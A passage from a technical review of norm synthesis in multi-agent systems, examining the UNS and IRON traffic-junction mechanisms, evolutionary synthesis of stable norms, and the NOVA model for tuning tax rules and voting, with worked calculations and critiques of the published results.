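The utility function also does not account for how waiting is distributed among ordinary vehicles, because one car that waits for ten steps counts the same as ten cars that each wait for one. If a car on a quiet side road meets a steady stream on the main road, UNS stops the side road at every step because stopping the main road would hold up more vehicles. The car waits until the main road clears or enough others have queued behind it. While IRON may give one side permanent priority by chance, UNS tends to favour the busier side, which reduces the average wait but can leave a few drivers waiting for a very long time. A turn-taking norm like the one for the producer and its two consumers would prevent this, but it needs a record of who went last.

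UNS also gives up an advantage that norms have under IRON, where a car can work out from its own surroundings whether it has to stop. Under UNS, both cars may perceive a reason to stop, and neither knows how long the other's queue is or whether there is an ambulance in it. The central unit therefore has to settle each such encounter and tell the cars the result in time. This is close to the appeal to a central controller that Shoham and Tennenholtz hoped conventions would make unnecessary. Riad and Golpayegani list two remedies as future work: decentralising the architecture and letting the agents, rather than the system, choose between norms.

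Dismissing a norm also removes a safeguard. If two cars must both stop, they collide only if both break their norms. Once UNS dismisses one car's norm, a violation by the other is enough to cause a crash.

### Tests at the junction

Riad and Golpayegani tested UNS against IRON on the simulated junction used in the original IRON experiments. Between two and eight vehicles enter at each step, with 12 priority vehicles for every 100 ordinary ones. They tested violation rates of 0%, 10% and 70%, and averaged the results over 10 runs. They define the violation rate as the proportion of agents that obey the norms, but this must be a mistake, because they describe the 0% case as one in which all vehicles obey.

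| Result | UNS, 10% violations | IRON, 10% violations | UNS, 70% violations | IRON, 70% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait of all vehicles, in steps | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.53 |
| Total wait of priority vehicles, in steps | 8.09 | 12 | 8.92 | 9.24 |
| Collisions compared with IRON | 51% fewer | | 4.66% fewer | |

UNS does much better at a violation rate of 10%. Priority vehicles wait about a third less in total, and there are 0.08 collisions per step instead of 0.17. The average wait of all vehicles is about 45% lower, although the 1.5 for UNS is its steady level after step 322 and excludes the early period when UNS had few norms.

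At 70%, UNS is still ahead on all three measures, but only by 3% to 5%. The gap should be smaller, because the central unit's choice of norm matters little if vehicles ignore most norms. The total wait of priority vehicles under UNS rises by 10.3% between the two rates. Riad and Golpayegani give 9.30%, which is the increase divided by the later figure instead of the earlier one.

IRON's waits are shorter at a violation rate of 70% than at 10%, both for all vehicles and for priority vehicles. Riad and Golpayegani call the decrease in the average wait unexplained. A likely cause is that violations end standoffs. Suppose two cars each have a norm that requires them to stop for the other, and each breaks it with a probability of 10% per step. The chance that at least one moves in a given step is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the standoff lasts about five steps on average. With a probability of 70%, the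 chance is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so the standoff usually ends in the first step.

When no vehicles violated norms, IRON deadlocked and could not continue the simulation. It had created incompatible norms after separate collisions, so two lines of vehicles obeyed them and stood at the junction indefinitely. UNS avoids this by requiring one vehicle to stop and letting the other go. Riad and Golpayegani give no waiting times or collision counts for UNS at 0% violations, so the test shows that traffic keeps moving but not how well.

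The deadlock is the most convincing result because it follows from the norms themselves, not from a difference between averages. Not every set of norms that IRON produces causes it. The four-norm example that Morales and colleagues published has a norm to give way to the left but no matching norm for the right, and cars that followed those four norms crossed the junction without getting stuck. Morales and colleagues never included a fully obedient population in their experiments.

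IRON might also avoid the deadlock without a utility function. Morales and colleagues give both collisions and traffic jams as examples of conflicts. If a designer defined a standstill as a conflict, the norms the cars were obeying at the time would lose effectiveness, and IRON might eventually drop one of them. Riad and Golpayegani did not test this variant.

### How much the numbers support

These results all come from one junction and one baseline. IRON does not try to reduce waiting, so it is easy to beat on waiting time. Traffic lights that respond to queues would be a harder baseline, as would a handwritten rule that lets priority vehicles go first and then the longer queue. Riad and Golpayegani also report no significance tests and no measure of how much the 10 runs varied. The differences of 3% to 5% at a violation rate of 70% could therefore be due to chance. The differences at a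 rate of 10% are larger, so chance is a less likely explanation, but without a measure of spread, it is hard to say how much less likely.

Even if the gains at 10% are real, the tests do not isolate their cause. UNS writes more norms than IRON, resolves standoffs and weighs the objectives, and the tests combined all three changes. A version of UNS that chose at random between incompatible norms would also prevent most standoffs. If it reduced waiting by nearly as much, the utility function would account for little of the improvement. The drop in collisions is harder to explain, since letting one car go makes a collision more likely if the other violates its norm. UNS may learn faster because it can create a norm for each car involved in a single collision.

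The 8.09 steps are a total for all priority vehicles, so they do not give the wait for a single ambulance. If this total and the average of 1.5 steps cover the same vehicles, ambulances wait less than the average vehicle only if at least six of them are on the road at once. At the ratio used in the tests, that would mean more than 50 vehicles on a grid with 72 road cells. The junction may have been that crowded, but without the number of vehicles it is impossible to tell whether ambulances got through faster than other traffic.

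Anyone who wants to rebuild UNS should also be careful with its effectiveness formula. In IRON's version, the numerator contains the cases in which cars followed the norm safely. Riad and Golpayegani print it with the cases that ended in a collision:

printed effectiveness reward = (*w*₂ × harmful applications) / (*w*₁ × safe applications + *w*₂ × harmful applications)

With IRON's weights, the printed formula would give a norm that cars followed eight times safely and once with a collision a reward of 5/13 = 0.38 instead of 8/13 = 0.62. A norm that never failed would get 0, and one that always failed would get 1. The formula is probably a misprint, because Riad and Golpayegani describe effective norms as those that lead to the fewest conflicts and state that UNS inherits its evaluation from IRON. If the program had used the printed formula, it would have tended to drop the norms that worked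 best, which would be hard to reconcile with the low number of collisions.

When UNS dismisses a norm, the released car does what the norm forbids, and Riad and Golpayegani do not explain whether this counts as a violation in the inherited scores. If it does, the violation is usually harmless, because the other car has stopped. Each successful choice by UNS would then lower the norm's necessity, until the central unit dropped the norm and the bias towards one side returned. If it does not count, a fully obedient population provides no evidence about necessity, as in IRON.

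### Agents with other objectives

Riad and Golpayegani present UNS as a mechanism for agents with several objectives, which may conflict with each other or with the norms. Their formal model gives each agent its own objectives but assumes that these are a subset of the system's. This rules out a driver who wants a shorter trip at other people's expense, the kind of driver most likely to break a norm. In the tests, the vehicles differ in type, but the utility function includes only the system's two objectives.

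The paper starts from the idea that agents need a way to judge how a norm would affect their objectives and decide whether to adopt it. In UNS, the central unit makes this decision for them. Alcaraz describes a later framework in which agents can request new norms. The system can also revise its norms to help individual agents, as long as the changes do not conflict with its own objectives.

The central unit also needs information about each agent's needs. Riad and Golpayegani give the example of a driver who normally drives slowly with a child in the car but has to drive fast when the child has a medical emergency. The two norms are incompatible, and the right choice depends on a fact that a traffic camera cannot detect. The driver could report the emergency, but any driver in a hurry could falsely report one. With an exchange rate of *N* + 1, a false report would greatly benefit the driver,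 and nothing in UNS discourages it.

*Run-Time Norms Synthesis in Dynamic Environments with Changing Objectives* (Riad, Ghanadbashi and Golpayegani, 2022) addresses objectives that change during operation. UNS can already handle some of these changes because its utility function is separate from its norms. If a city decides that buses should also have priority, the designer can add their waiting time to the function, and UNS can apply the new function at the next step without waiting for new collisions. This works only if choosing among the existing norms can serve the new objective. All the norms in the junction tests forbid a vehicle from going, and UNS creates new ones only after a collision. If the city wanted to reduce noise at night, it would need norms about speed, and no collision at this junction would lead UNS to create one.

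## Evolutionary synthesis: finding norms that self-interested agents keep

A norm that prevents collisions may not last, because drivers who do better without it may stop following it. Neither IRON nor UNS checks for this. In 2017, Morales and colleagues presented an evolutionary norm synthesis system that looks for norms no agent would gain by abandoning. It gives different agents different norms for the same situation, measures how well each agent does, and lets the norms whose followers do better spread.

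### From a collision to four competing norms

The system detects collisions as IRON does, but it treats the situation one tick earlier as a game, meaning an encounter in which each agent's result depends on what the others do. At a junction the game has two roles, the car on the left and the car on the right, and each car can go or stop. Where IRON would write a single norm, the evolutionary system writes one for every combination of prohibitions:

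- "never yield" forbids nothing
- "left yields" forbids a car to go when it is the one on the left
- "right yields" forbids a car to go when it is the one on the right
- "always stop" forbids a car to go in either role

Each norm goes to a quarter of the cars. A game with one role, such as following another car, has only two norms, "go" and "stop", and each goes to half of the cars. Every car therefore has its own normative system, with one norm for each game.

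The cars then drive, and the system records the rewards that each pairing of norms produces in each role. It averages these rewards into a payoff, using a discount factor β to give recent rewards more weight. If a pairing gave a car rewards of 1, 1 and then 0, a β of 0.8 weights them 0.64, 0.8 and 1. The payoff is 1.44 / 2.44 = 0.59, compared with a plain average of 0.67. The system has to measure payoffs because it cannot predict them. A car that stops correctly may still get 0 if another car hits it from behind.

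Morales and colleagues assume that agents always comply with whichever norm they hold, so the violation rate is zero by design. The model treats disobedience as a switch to another norm, so a driver who would ignore "left yields" counts as one who holds "never yield". This leaves out a driver who usually gives way but makes an exception when late for work.

### Fitness and replication

The fitness of a norm is meant to be the average payoff of an agent that follows it, across all roles and opponents. For a game with two roles, the formula is:

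*f*(*n*) = sum over both roles and all opposing norms *m* of [payoff of *n* against *m* × *F*(*n*) × *F*(*m*)]

Here *F*(*n*) is the share of agents that hold norm *n*. After each round, norms with above-average fitness gain agents and the others lose them:

new *F*(*n*) = *F*(*n*) + *F*(*n*) × [*f*(*n*) − Θ]

Θ is the average fitness of all the norms in the game, weighted by their shares.

In the paper's junction game, a car gets 0 if it collides, 1 if it moves safely and 0.7 if it stops safely. Suppose that half of the cars hold "never yield" and half hold "left yields", and that a car is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each combination of a car's side and the other car's norm then has a probability of 0.25. A car that never yields gets 1 only when it is on the right and the other car yields, so the fitness of its norm is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. A car that follows "left yields"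 gets 0.7 on the left against either norm, and on the right it gets 0 against "never yield" and 1 against its own norm. The fitness of "left yields" is therefore (0.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 1) × 0.25 = 0.60. The average fitness is 0.425, so the share of "left yields" rises from 50% to 58.75%.

This growth rule is a form of the replicator dynamics, which describe reproduction in biology and can describe imitation among agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) cites a proof by Schlag that the replicator dynamics arise when each agent compares its last payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and, if the other did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. In the traffic simulation, however, the system redistributes the norms to match the new shares, and the cars do not copy each other.

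The standard fitness formula weights payoffs only by how often an agent meets each kind of opponent, but this one also multiplies by the norm's own share. In the example, the share of one half cancels the factor of two for the two roles. In other cases the formula favours whichever norm is already common. Suppose that 99% of cars always stop and 1% never yield. Cars that never yield average 0.99 per encounter and the others average 0.70, so "never yield" ought to spread. But by the printed formula its fitness is only 0.02, against 1.39 for "always stop", so it would shrink. The argument below uses plain averages per encounter instead, but some of the experiments may depend on the formula.

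### Why "left yields" is stable

A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once almost all agents follow it, an agent that switches to any other norm does worse. It is also stable if the switching agent does equally well, provided the established norm does better against the new norm than the new norm does against itself. The table shows what one car earns when all the others follow "left yields" and the car is on the left as often as on the right.

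| The car's own norm | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left yields | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Always stop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Never yield | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Right yields | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

No car gains by switching, so "left yields" is stable, and by symmetry so is "right yields". The other two norms are unstable. If every car always stops, each gets 0.70, but a car that switches to never yielding gets 1. If no car ever yields, they all collide and get 0, but a car that switches to stopping gets 0.70.

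The condition has to average over roles. Morales and colleagues state it for each role separately, and "left yields" would fail that version because a car on the right gets 1 whether it follows "left yields" or "never yield".

When all four norms are equally common, "always stop" has the highest payoff, 0.70, compared with 0.60 for each one-sided norm and 0.50 for "never yield". "Always stop" therefore spreads at first. As more cars stop, going ahead becomes safer, and a small chance lead for either one-sided norm can then grow. If only the two one-sided norms remain, the more common one has the higher payoff, so the tipping point is 50%.

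### Stable, but not necessarily fair or efficient

No agent gains by abandoning a stable convention alone, but a different convention may be better for all of them. Suppose the road from the left runs uphill, so that a car stopping there gets only 0.3. A car then averages (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65 under "left yields" and would average 0.85 under "right yields". "Left yields" is still stable, because a driver who switches alone gets 0.35. The better convention takes over only if at least 30% of drivers adopt it together.

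Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, explains why such norms last. They arise from historical accident rather than choice, and are hard to dislodge once people expect others to follow them. Young also describes models in which agents occasionally choose at random, which lets a population move from one convention to another. In the long run, these random choices favour some conventions, though not always the efficient ones. For example, suppose two commodities could each serve as money and are also useful as jewellery. The efficient choice is the one with the higher total benefit from both uses, but the process selects the one with the higher total when the jewellery benefit is counted twice.

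Fairness isn't guaranteed either. Fitness averages over both roles, so it hides the disadvantage of a commuter who always arrives from the left. Under "left yields" this driver gets 0.7 at every encounter, while drivers from the right get 1. The driver still follows the norm, because driving on would cause a collision. In another of Young's examples, two parties, such as a landowner and a tenant, can agree on contracts that pay them 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, and random mistakes favour the equal split. The junction game has no such compromise, because each of its efficient norms makes the same side wait every time.

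A shared signal could provide one, as a traffic light does when it gives each side its turn. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses how norms that depend on random environmental signals spread under the replicator dynamics. The 2017 system could not find such a norm, because it only generates prohibitions for the roles in a game, and replication cannot introduce a norm that no agent holds.

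The missing norm can matter a great deal. If cars could choose only between "never yield" and "always stop", both norms would survive. Morales and colleagues put the stable mixture at half and half, but with their rewards, both norms give cars the same average reward, 0.70, when 30% of cars never yield. At that mixture, 9% of encounters would end in a collision.

### How the rewards price a collision

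The three rewards already fix how much safety counts against speed. Compared with moving safely, a stop lowers a car's reward by 0.3 and a collision lowers it by 1, so one collision is as bad as about three stops. Morales and colleagues call cars with these rewards highly averse to colliding, but the rewards still favor one collision over four short stops, a trade few people would accept.

At the junction, the reward for stopping, *s*, hardly affects which norm is stable. A car that follows "left yields" in a population that does the same averages (1 + *s*) / 2. The alternatives give *s*, 0.5 and *s* / 2, all lower for any *s* between 0 and 1. The reward for stopping matters when driving on is only sometimes dangerous, as when a car drives behind another that may or may not stop. If the risk of a collision is *c*, driving on gives an average reward of 1 − *c*, which is higher than the reward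 for a safe stop whenever *c* is below 1 − *s*.

| Reward for stopping | Stops that cost as much as one collision | Driving on pays if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% |

A norm that lets cars keep going when the risk of collision is 25% could therefore be stable. Whoever sets the rewards decides the trade-off, as the designer of UNS does with a utility function.

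The rewards also penalize a standoff only mildly. In the 2017 game, a car that stops gets 0.7 whether or not the other car moves, so two cars that wait for each other forever each get 0.7 at every step. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, describes the same two drivers at a crossroads but assumes that both are worse off if both slow down than if only one does, since they still have to settle who goes first.

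### The traffic experiments

Morales and colleagues tested the system on two crossing roads on a 7 by 7 grid. Each car perceives four cells: one on its left, two in front and one on its right. Collided cars block the road for five ticks. Simulations run in rounds of 200 ticks, with replication after each round. The system counts as converged when the shares of all norms have stayed the same for 30 rounds.

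In 1,000 simulations with rewards of 0, 0.7 and 1, convergence took 54 rounds on average. The system found 64 different games, which fall into four types.

| Encounter | Games | Norms the cars adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars cross and one has to stop | 12 | "left yields" 49%, "right yields" 51% |
| Two cars cross at a blocked junction and both have to stop | 7 | "always stop" 100% |
| A car follows another that may stop | 40 | "stop" 90%, "go" 10% |
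| A car follows another in a traffic jam | 5 | "stop" 100% |

The even split in the first row fits the theory, since nothing in the game favours either side. The third row covers the same situation as IRON's preventive norm. Its result reflects the size of the penalty for a collision, since some cars accept the risk to save time. One table in the paper swaps the 90% and the 10%, but the text and the later results support the figures here.

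A second experiment varied the weight of safety against speed by raising the reward for stopping from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 1,000 simulations at each value. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with a revised system called SENSE.

| Reward for stopping | Rounds to converge, 2017 | Rounds to converge, 2018 | Collisions avoided, 2017 | Collisions avoided, 2018 |
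|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 286 | 278 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 281 to 189 | 269 to 185 | up to 80% | up to 82% |
| 0.7 | 54 | 54 | up to 93% | up to 93% |
| 1 | higher again | 237 | 100% | 100% |

Cars adopt "never yield" when stopping earns no reward, and they avoid no collisions. If stopping earns as much as moving, they adopt "always stop" at every crossing, which prevents all collisions but leaves them standing still indefinitely. Rewards of 0.7 and 0.8 for stopping gave the best results. Even then, some cars that were following others drove on, so the claim that the norms avoid collisions is fully true only for crossing cars.

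The results for low rewards are worse than stability alone would predict. "Left yields" is still stable at a reward of 0.1, but in the 2017 results at most 73% of the crossing games ended with the best norm when the reward was between 0.1 and 0.3. This is probably because of how the population starts. When the four norms are equally common and the reward is 0.1, "never yield" has an average payoff of 0.5, the one-sided norms 0.3 and "always stop" 0.1, so the population first moves towards "never yield", which causes collisions. The fitness formula, as printed, could then keep it there. If only "never yield" and "left yields" remain, the formula lets "never yield" take over whenever more than 55% of cars hold it, even though its average payoff is lower than that of "left yields" at every mixture of the two.

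The 2018 results confirm the earlier ones less strongly than they seem to. SENSE replaced the replication rule with new *F*(*n*) = *F*(*n*) × *f*(*n*) / Θ, which in the earlier example would raise "left yields" from 50% to 71% instead of to 59%. It also added an action, found 89 games instead of 64 and required 100 stable rounds instead of 30. Yet the reported average is still 54 rounds and the split is still 49% to 51%, which would be a surprising coincidence if these were new runs.

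An earlier variant produced a less even split. In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues ran 500 simulations in which cars broke their norms 10% of the time and stopping carried no penalty. To avoid needless stops, this version scored norms on necessity as well as effectiveness, as IRON does. All runs converged, 67% to one set of norms for giving way to the right and 18% to one for giving way to the left. The paper does not explain why giving way to the right was so much more common.

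### Mutants and aggressive drivers

To test stability, Morales and colleagues ran 100 simulations that each began with every car following the same synthesised normative system. In each of 400 rounds, they introduced mutant cars with randomly chosen alternative norms. The original system prevailed in all 100.

The mutant test is mild. In the 2018 version, each round changes about 10% of the norms of 10 cars out of 100. That makes 89 changes across 89 games, or about one car per game, whereas overturning a yielding convention takes half of the population. If the program used the printed fitness formula, such rare norms would also have lost however well they worked. The payoff table is therefore better evidence of stability at the junction.

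SENSE also accounts for norms whose value depends on other norms, which a single game misses. For example, a car that yields at the junction is safe only if the car behind it stops too. Morales and colleagues tested this with drivers who behave aggressively on the approach and calm down at the junction. Cars could also accelerate, moving two cells at once. The cars at the junction adopted norms that made one of them accelerate and cross first rather than yield, and the cars behind adopted "go". The car from the left crossed first half of the time, and the car from the right the other half.

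Morales and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from behind, since a car that stopped would risk a rear-end collision. However, the test also changed the rewards of every car, to 0.7 for accelerating and 0.35 for stopping. Cars at the junction therefore had a reason to accelerate even with no car behind them. A test that changed only the behaviour of the following cars would distinguish between the two explanations.

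### Learning in a simulator

The 2017 paper describes a system that learns while the agents operate, but the method would be dangerous on a real road. When the four norms are equally common, half of the cars on each side drive on, so a quarter of junction encounters end in a collision. The 2018 paper presents SENSE as a design-time tool that evolves norms in a simulator before the agents start. It only sketches a run-time version, in which each agent would record its own encounters, predict which norms are stable and adopt them. The designer must know the agents' preferences in advance, and the norms may no longer be stable if those preferences change.

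The method also cannot serve an objective that the agents do not share. Cars adopt norms against collisions only because collisions harm them. Sanctions could change which behaviour is in an agent's interest, but Morales and colleagues left them to future work.

Within each run of the main experiments, all drivers have the same rewards. Mixing drivers with different rewards might matter little at the junction, because a yielding convention is stable for any reward for stopping between 0 and 1. But on the approach, at a collision risk of 20%, a driver with a reward of 0.9 for stopping would want to stop, while one with a reward of 0.1 would want to drive on. The experiments do not show which norm a mixed population would adopt, or whose preferences it would reflect.

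## NOVA: setting tax rules for groups with different values

NOVA (Norms Optimisation and Value Alignment Model), which Riad and colleagues presented in 2023, is designed for groups with different values, whereas all drivers in the main evolutionary experiments want the same things. A central authority collects each group's values, searches for rules that offer good trade-offs between them, and lets the agents vote on which to adopt. The test case is a simulated society in which a government taxes its citizens and redistributes the money.

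NOVA works off-line, searching in a simulator and finishing before the rules take effect. Riad and colleagues left a run-time version for future work. A run-time mechanism that serves several groups would still have to find the available trade-offs and choose one.

### Rules as numbers to tune

Unlike IRON and UNS, which create new norms, NOVA takes a fixed list of norms and sets the numbers in them, such as the tax rate for the poorest citizens. These numbers are the decision variables of an optimisation problem, and the society's values, such as equality, are its objectives. A formula for each value scores the society that the norms produce. Riad and colleagues keep norms and values separate because the two can conflict, as when a community values equality but exempts older people from tax.

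The tax model comes from Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. It has 200 citizens, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. Ranking them by wealth gives five groups of 40, from group 1, the poorest, to group 5, the richest. Four norms contain 12 numbers:

- a tax rate for each group, as a share of wealth
- the share of the common fund that each group gets back, where the five shares must add up to 100%
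- the probability of catching a tax evader, which may not exceed 50% because enforcement is difficult
- the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax

At each step, law-abiding citizens pay their taxes and the government catches some of the evaders. A caught evader who cannot pay in full hands over all their wealth, so nobody goes into debt. The fund earns 5% interest, and the government pays it out. Citizens then move to the group that matches their new wealth.

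Only the tax norm is a rule that citizens can break. The redistribution shares and the catch rate determine what the government does, and the fine is a sanction. In Montes and Sierra's model, evaders always try to evade, so the fine can make them poorer but cannot deter them.

### Five values and their formulas

| Value | Who holds it | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The government | 1 − 2 × Gini index |
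| Fairness | Group 3 | 2 × share of evaders who are in group 1 − 1 |
| Wealth | Group 5 | group 5's wealth / everyone's wealth |
| Gained amount | Group 4 | group 4's gain in wealth / common fund |
| Collect portion | Group 1 | 1 − group 1's tax rate |

Group 2 holds no value. Riad and colleagues included it to see how other people's values affect citizens who have none of their own.

The Gini index measures inequality as the average difference in wealth between two citizens, divided by twice the average wealth. If one citizen has 40 and another has 60, the average difference over all four ordered pairs, including each citizen paired with themselves, is 10. The Gini index is then 10 / (2 × 50) = 0.1, and equality is 0.8.

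Fairness here depends only on the share of evaders who are in the poorest group. It is 1 when all of them are, 0 when half are, and −1 when none are. It does not measure how the rules treat people who pay their taxes.

Some of these values cannot all score highly, whatever the rules. If group 5 holds a share *x* of all wealth, the most equal distribution is one in which everyone inside group 5 has the same amount and everyone outside it has the same amount. The Gini index is then *x* − 0.2, so:

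equality ≤ 1 − 2(*x* − 0.2) = 1.4 − 2*x*

Perfect equality therefore leaves group 5 with exactly 20% of the wealth. If group 5 owned everything, equality could not exceed −0.6.

### Optimising one value at a time

Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate rule sets. It creates new candidates by combining the numbers in successful ones, and carries the best over unchanged. A candidate's score is its average result over 500 simulated runs of ten steps each. Each search optimised a single value.

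The best rules for equality score 0.95. They tax every group between 20% and 35%, so richer citizens pay more in absolute terms, and they redistribute the fund fairly evenly. However, these rules score −0.28 on fairness, meaning only 36% of evaders end up in the poorest group. Some evaders become the richest people in the society because they keep the money they would have paid in tax.

The best rules for fairness scored 0.93. They tax the two richest groups at 72% and 66% and add a fine of 56%, so an evader caught in either group loses everything. The poorest group pays 1% and gets back only 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there. The middle group, mostly law-abiding citizens, receives 42%. These rules still score 0.60 on equality.

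Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, measured how much each norm contributes to these scores. They switched the norms off in every combination, replacing them with zero taxes, equal redistribution shares, a zero catch rate and no fine. A norm's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the score when that norm is switched back on. The tax rates account for 0.50 of the total gain of 0.61 in equality. For fairness, the catch rate contributes 0.46, the redistribution shares 0.45, the fine 0.42 and the tax rates 0.19.

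The 2022 paper also optimised both values together in two ways. Maximising the product of the two scores gave a fairness of 0.88 and an equality of 0.71, while maximising the lower of the two gave 0.74 for both. Each method fixes the trade-off before the search begins, as the summed utility in UNS does, and returns a single set of rules.

### Searching for the front

NOVA instead searches for the whole Pareto front. Each candidate is a list of the 12 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm scores the candidates on every value in each generation and ranks them, for example by which ones dominate others. It then combines good candidates and makes small random changes, on average to about one number per candidate. The search runs for 500 generations, with up to 100 candidates when the objectives are equality and fairness, and up to 210 when the objectives are all five values.

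This search needs no weights, but the front it produces includes extreme solutions. A May 2023 preprint by Riad and colleagues, which did not yet include the vote, lists the best solution found for each of the five values. The best one for group 5 gives it 99.9% of all wealth and taxes the poorest group at 98%. It belongs to the front because no other solution gives group 5 more. Dominance removes only solutions that sacrifice one value without helping another, so unjust solutions can remain.

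The list also shows that some values are compatible. The solution with the highest gain for group 4 charges group 1 no tax, so both groups get the best possible score. But equality falls to −0.49, and group 5 holds 86% of the wealth.

### Measuring a front by hypervolume

Each algorithm returns many solutions, so comparing algorithms requires a measure of the whole set. One such measure is hypervolume, the size of the region between a reference point and the solutions. With two objectives, it is an area.

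For example, with a reference point of (0, 0), one set of rules might have a fairness of 0.80 and an equality of 0.86, and another might have 0.93 and 0.59. The rectangle below the first point has an area of 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688. The rectangle below the second adds only the strip between fairness values of 0.80 and 0.93, which has an area of 0.13 × 0.59 = 0.077. Together they cover 0.765. A dominated solution adds no area, because its rectangle lies inside another one.

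Riad and colleagues placed the reference point at the worst results any algorithm found. They also used IGD+, which measures how far an algorithm's solutions fall short of the best front all the algorithms found together. They ran four algorithms 30 times each and averaged the results.

| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
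| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

Higher is better for hypervolume, and lower is better for IGD+. With two values, NSGA-II has the best averages, but its lead over SPEA2 and MOEA/DD is not statistically significant. With five values, NSGA-II comes last on both measures, and MOEA/DD has the best averages. MOEA/DD's lead is significant on IGD+, but it ties with MOMBI2 on hypervolume.

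The likely reason is that dominance separates fewer pairs of candidates as the number of objectives grows. If two candidates have independent random scores, the probability that one dominates the other is 1/2 with two objectives but only 1/16 with five. NSGA-II ranks candidates mainly by dominance, so with five values it often has little basis for preferring one to another. MOEA/DD also divides the search into many smaller problems, each aimed at a different part of the front, so it still has a direction in which to improve. Which algorithm performs better therefore depends on how many values the rules have to serve, and a designer who adds a group may need a different algorithm.

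The averages from the same runs are identical to those in the preprint, where one solution for two values combined an equality of 0.9999 with the highest fairness score found. That solution leaves almost nothing to trade off, yet the compromise in NOVA's final results has a fairness of 0.80 and an equality of 0.86. Luck may explain part of the gap. Riad and colleagues ran their repeated simulations only after the search had ended, so a candidate could have scored almost perfectly in one favourable run. Montes and Sierra, by contrast, averaged 500 runs for every candidate during the search. The preprint's fairness scores are also hard to interpret, because they go up to 7 although the formula cannot exceed 1.

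### How the citizens vote

Once the search has produced a front, the government asks each of the 200 citizens to vote for one solution. The solution with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

Each citizen picks a norm at random, regardless of their group's value, gives it a high weight such as 0.8, and divides the remaining weight among the other norms. The citizen then multiplies the numbers in each solution by these weights and votes for the solution with the highest total. For tax rates and redistribution shares, only the numbers for the citizen's own group count.

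Taken literally, this procedure makes citizens who care about taxes vote to pay more. If one solution taxes group 1 at 2% and another at 70%, the tax rate adds 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 to the first solution's total and 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 to the second's. Group 1 values only a low tax rate, yet the solution that won the vote with five values taxes it at 70.5%, the highest rate of any group.

The procedure also favours some norms over others. If citizens are equally likely to choose each norm, about 50 want the highest catch rate and about 50 want the highest fine, whichever group they belong to. The other 100 split by group, so the highest tax rate or share for any one group gets only about ten votes. The solution with the highest catch rate or the highest fine will therefore usually win. This fits the published results, in which every solution chosen by the vote has a catch rate above 90%.

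### What a plurality vote does to minorities

Letting citizens vote for their group's value would fix the mismatch, but a plurality vote would still treat some groups badly because it counts only first choices. Rules that serve every group fairly well but are nobody's favourite get no votes.

Given the solutions in the preprint, groups 1 and 4 could both vote for the rules that give group 4 the largest gain, since those rules also exempt group 1 from tax. With 80 of the 200 votes, they would win if groups 3 and 5 each voted for their own favourite set of rules and group 2 did not vote as a bloc for either of those sets. The poorest citizens would then have helped to choose rules under which the richest fifth holds 86% of the wealth, because the only value they could express was a low tax rate. No voters represent the government's value, equality, so it influences only which solutions are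 on the ballot.

If the government repeated the vote each year, a group of 40 could lose this way every time, however strongly it objected, because nothing in the procedure gives losing groups a turn.

An alternative, Montes and Sierra's method of maximising the lowest score, guards against neglecting any one value. It works only if the scores are comparable, and NOVA's five scores are not. Under perfect equality, group 5 scores 0.20 for wealth and appears to be the worst-served group, although its members have as much as anyone else. If group 5 holds a share *x* of all wealth, its score is *x* and the equality score cannot exceed 1.4 − 2*x*, so the lower of the two scores is highest when both are about 0.47. The method would therefore push group 5's share from 20% towards 47%. Protecting minorities requires both a voting rule that counts more than first choices and formulas that do not give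 a low score to a group with an equal share.

### Did NOVA beat the single-value method?

Riad and colleagues report that NOVA outperformed Montes and Sierra's 2021 method while serving two values at once. The table lists both groups' published scores.

| Rules | Fairness | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra, optimised for equality | 0 according to Riad and colleagues, −0.28 in the original | 0.95 |
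| Montes and Sierra, optimised for fairness | 0.93 | 0.59 according to Riad and colleagues, 0.60 in the original |
| NOVA, compromise | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| NOVA, second solution | 0 | 0.93 |
| Montes and Sierra (2022), highest product | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Montes and Sierra (2022), highest minimum | 0.74 | 0.74 |

NOVA's compromise does not dominate either of the 2021 solutions, and neither of them dominates it. It has more equality than the 2021 rules for fairness and more fairness than the 2021 rules for equality. On the figures that Riad and colleagues print, the 2021 rules for equality dominate NOVA's second solution, because both have a fairness of 0 and the 2021 rules have more equality. If the 2021 rules are given their original fairness score of −0.28, neither solution dominates the other.

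NOVA compares better on hypervolume. From a reference point of (0, 0), its two solutions cover 0.688 and the two from 2021 cover about 0.55. This is good evidence for considering both values in the same search, but Montes and Sierra had already done so in 2022. NOVA's compromise dominates their solution with the highest minimum, but not the one with the highest product. Their four solutions cover 0.677, almost as much as NOVA's two.

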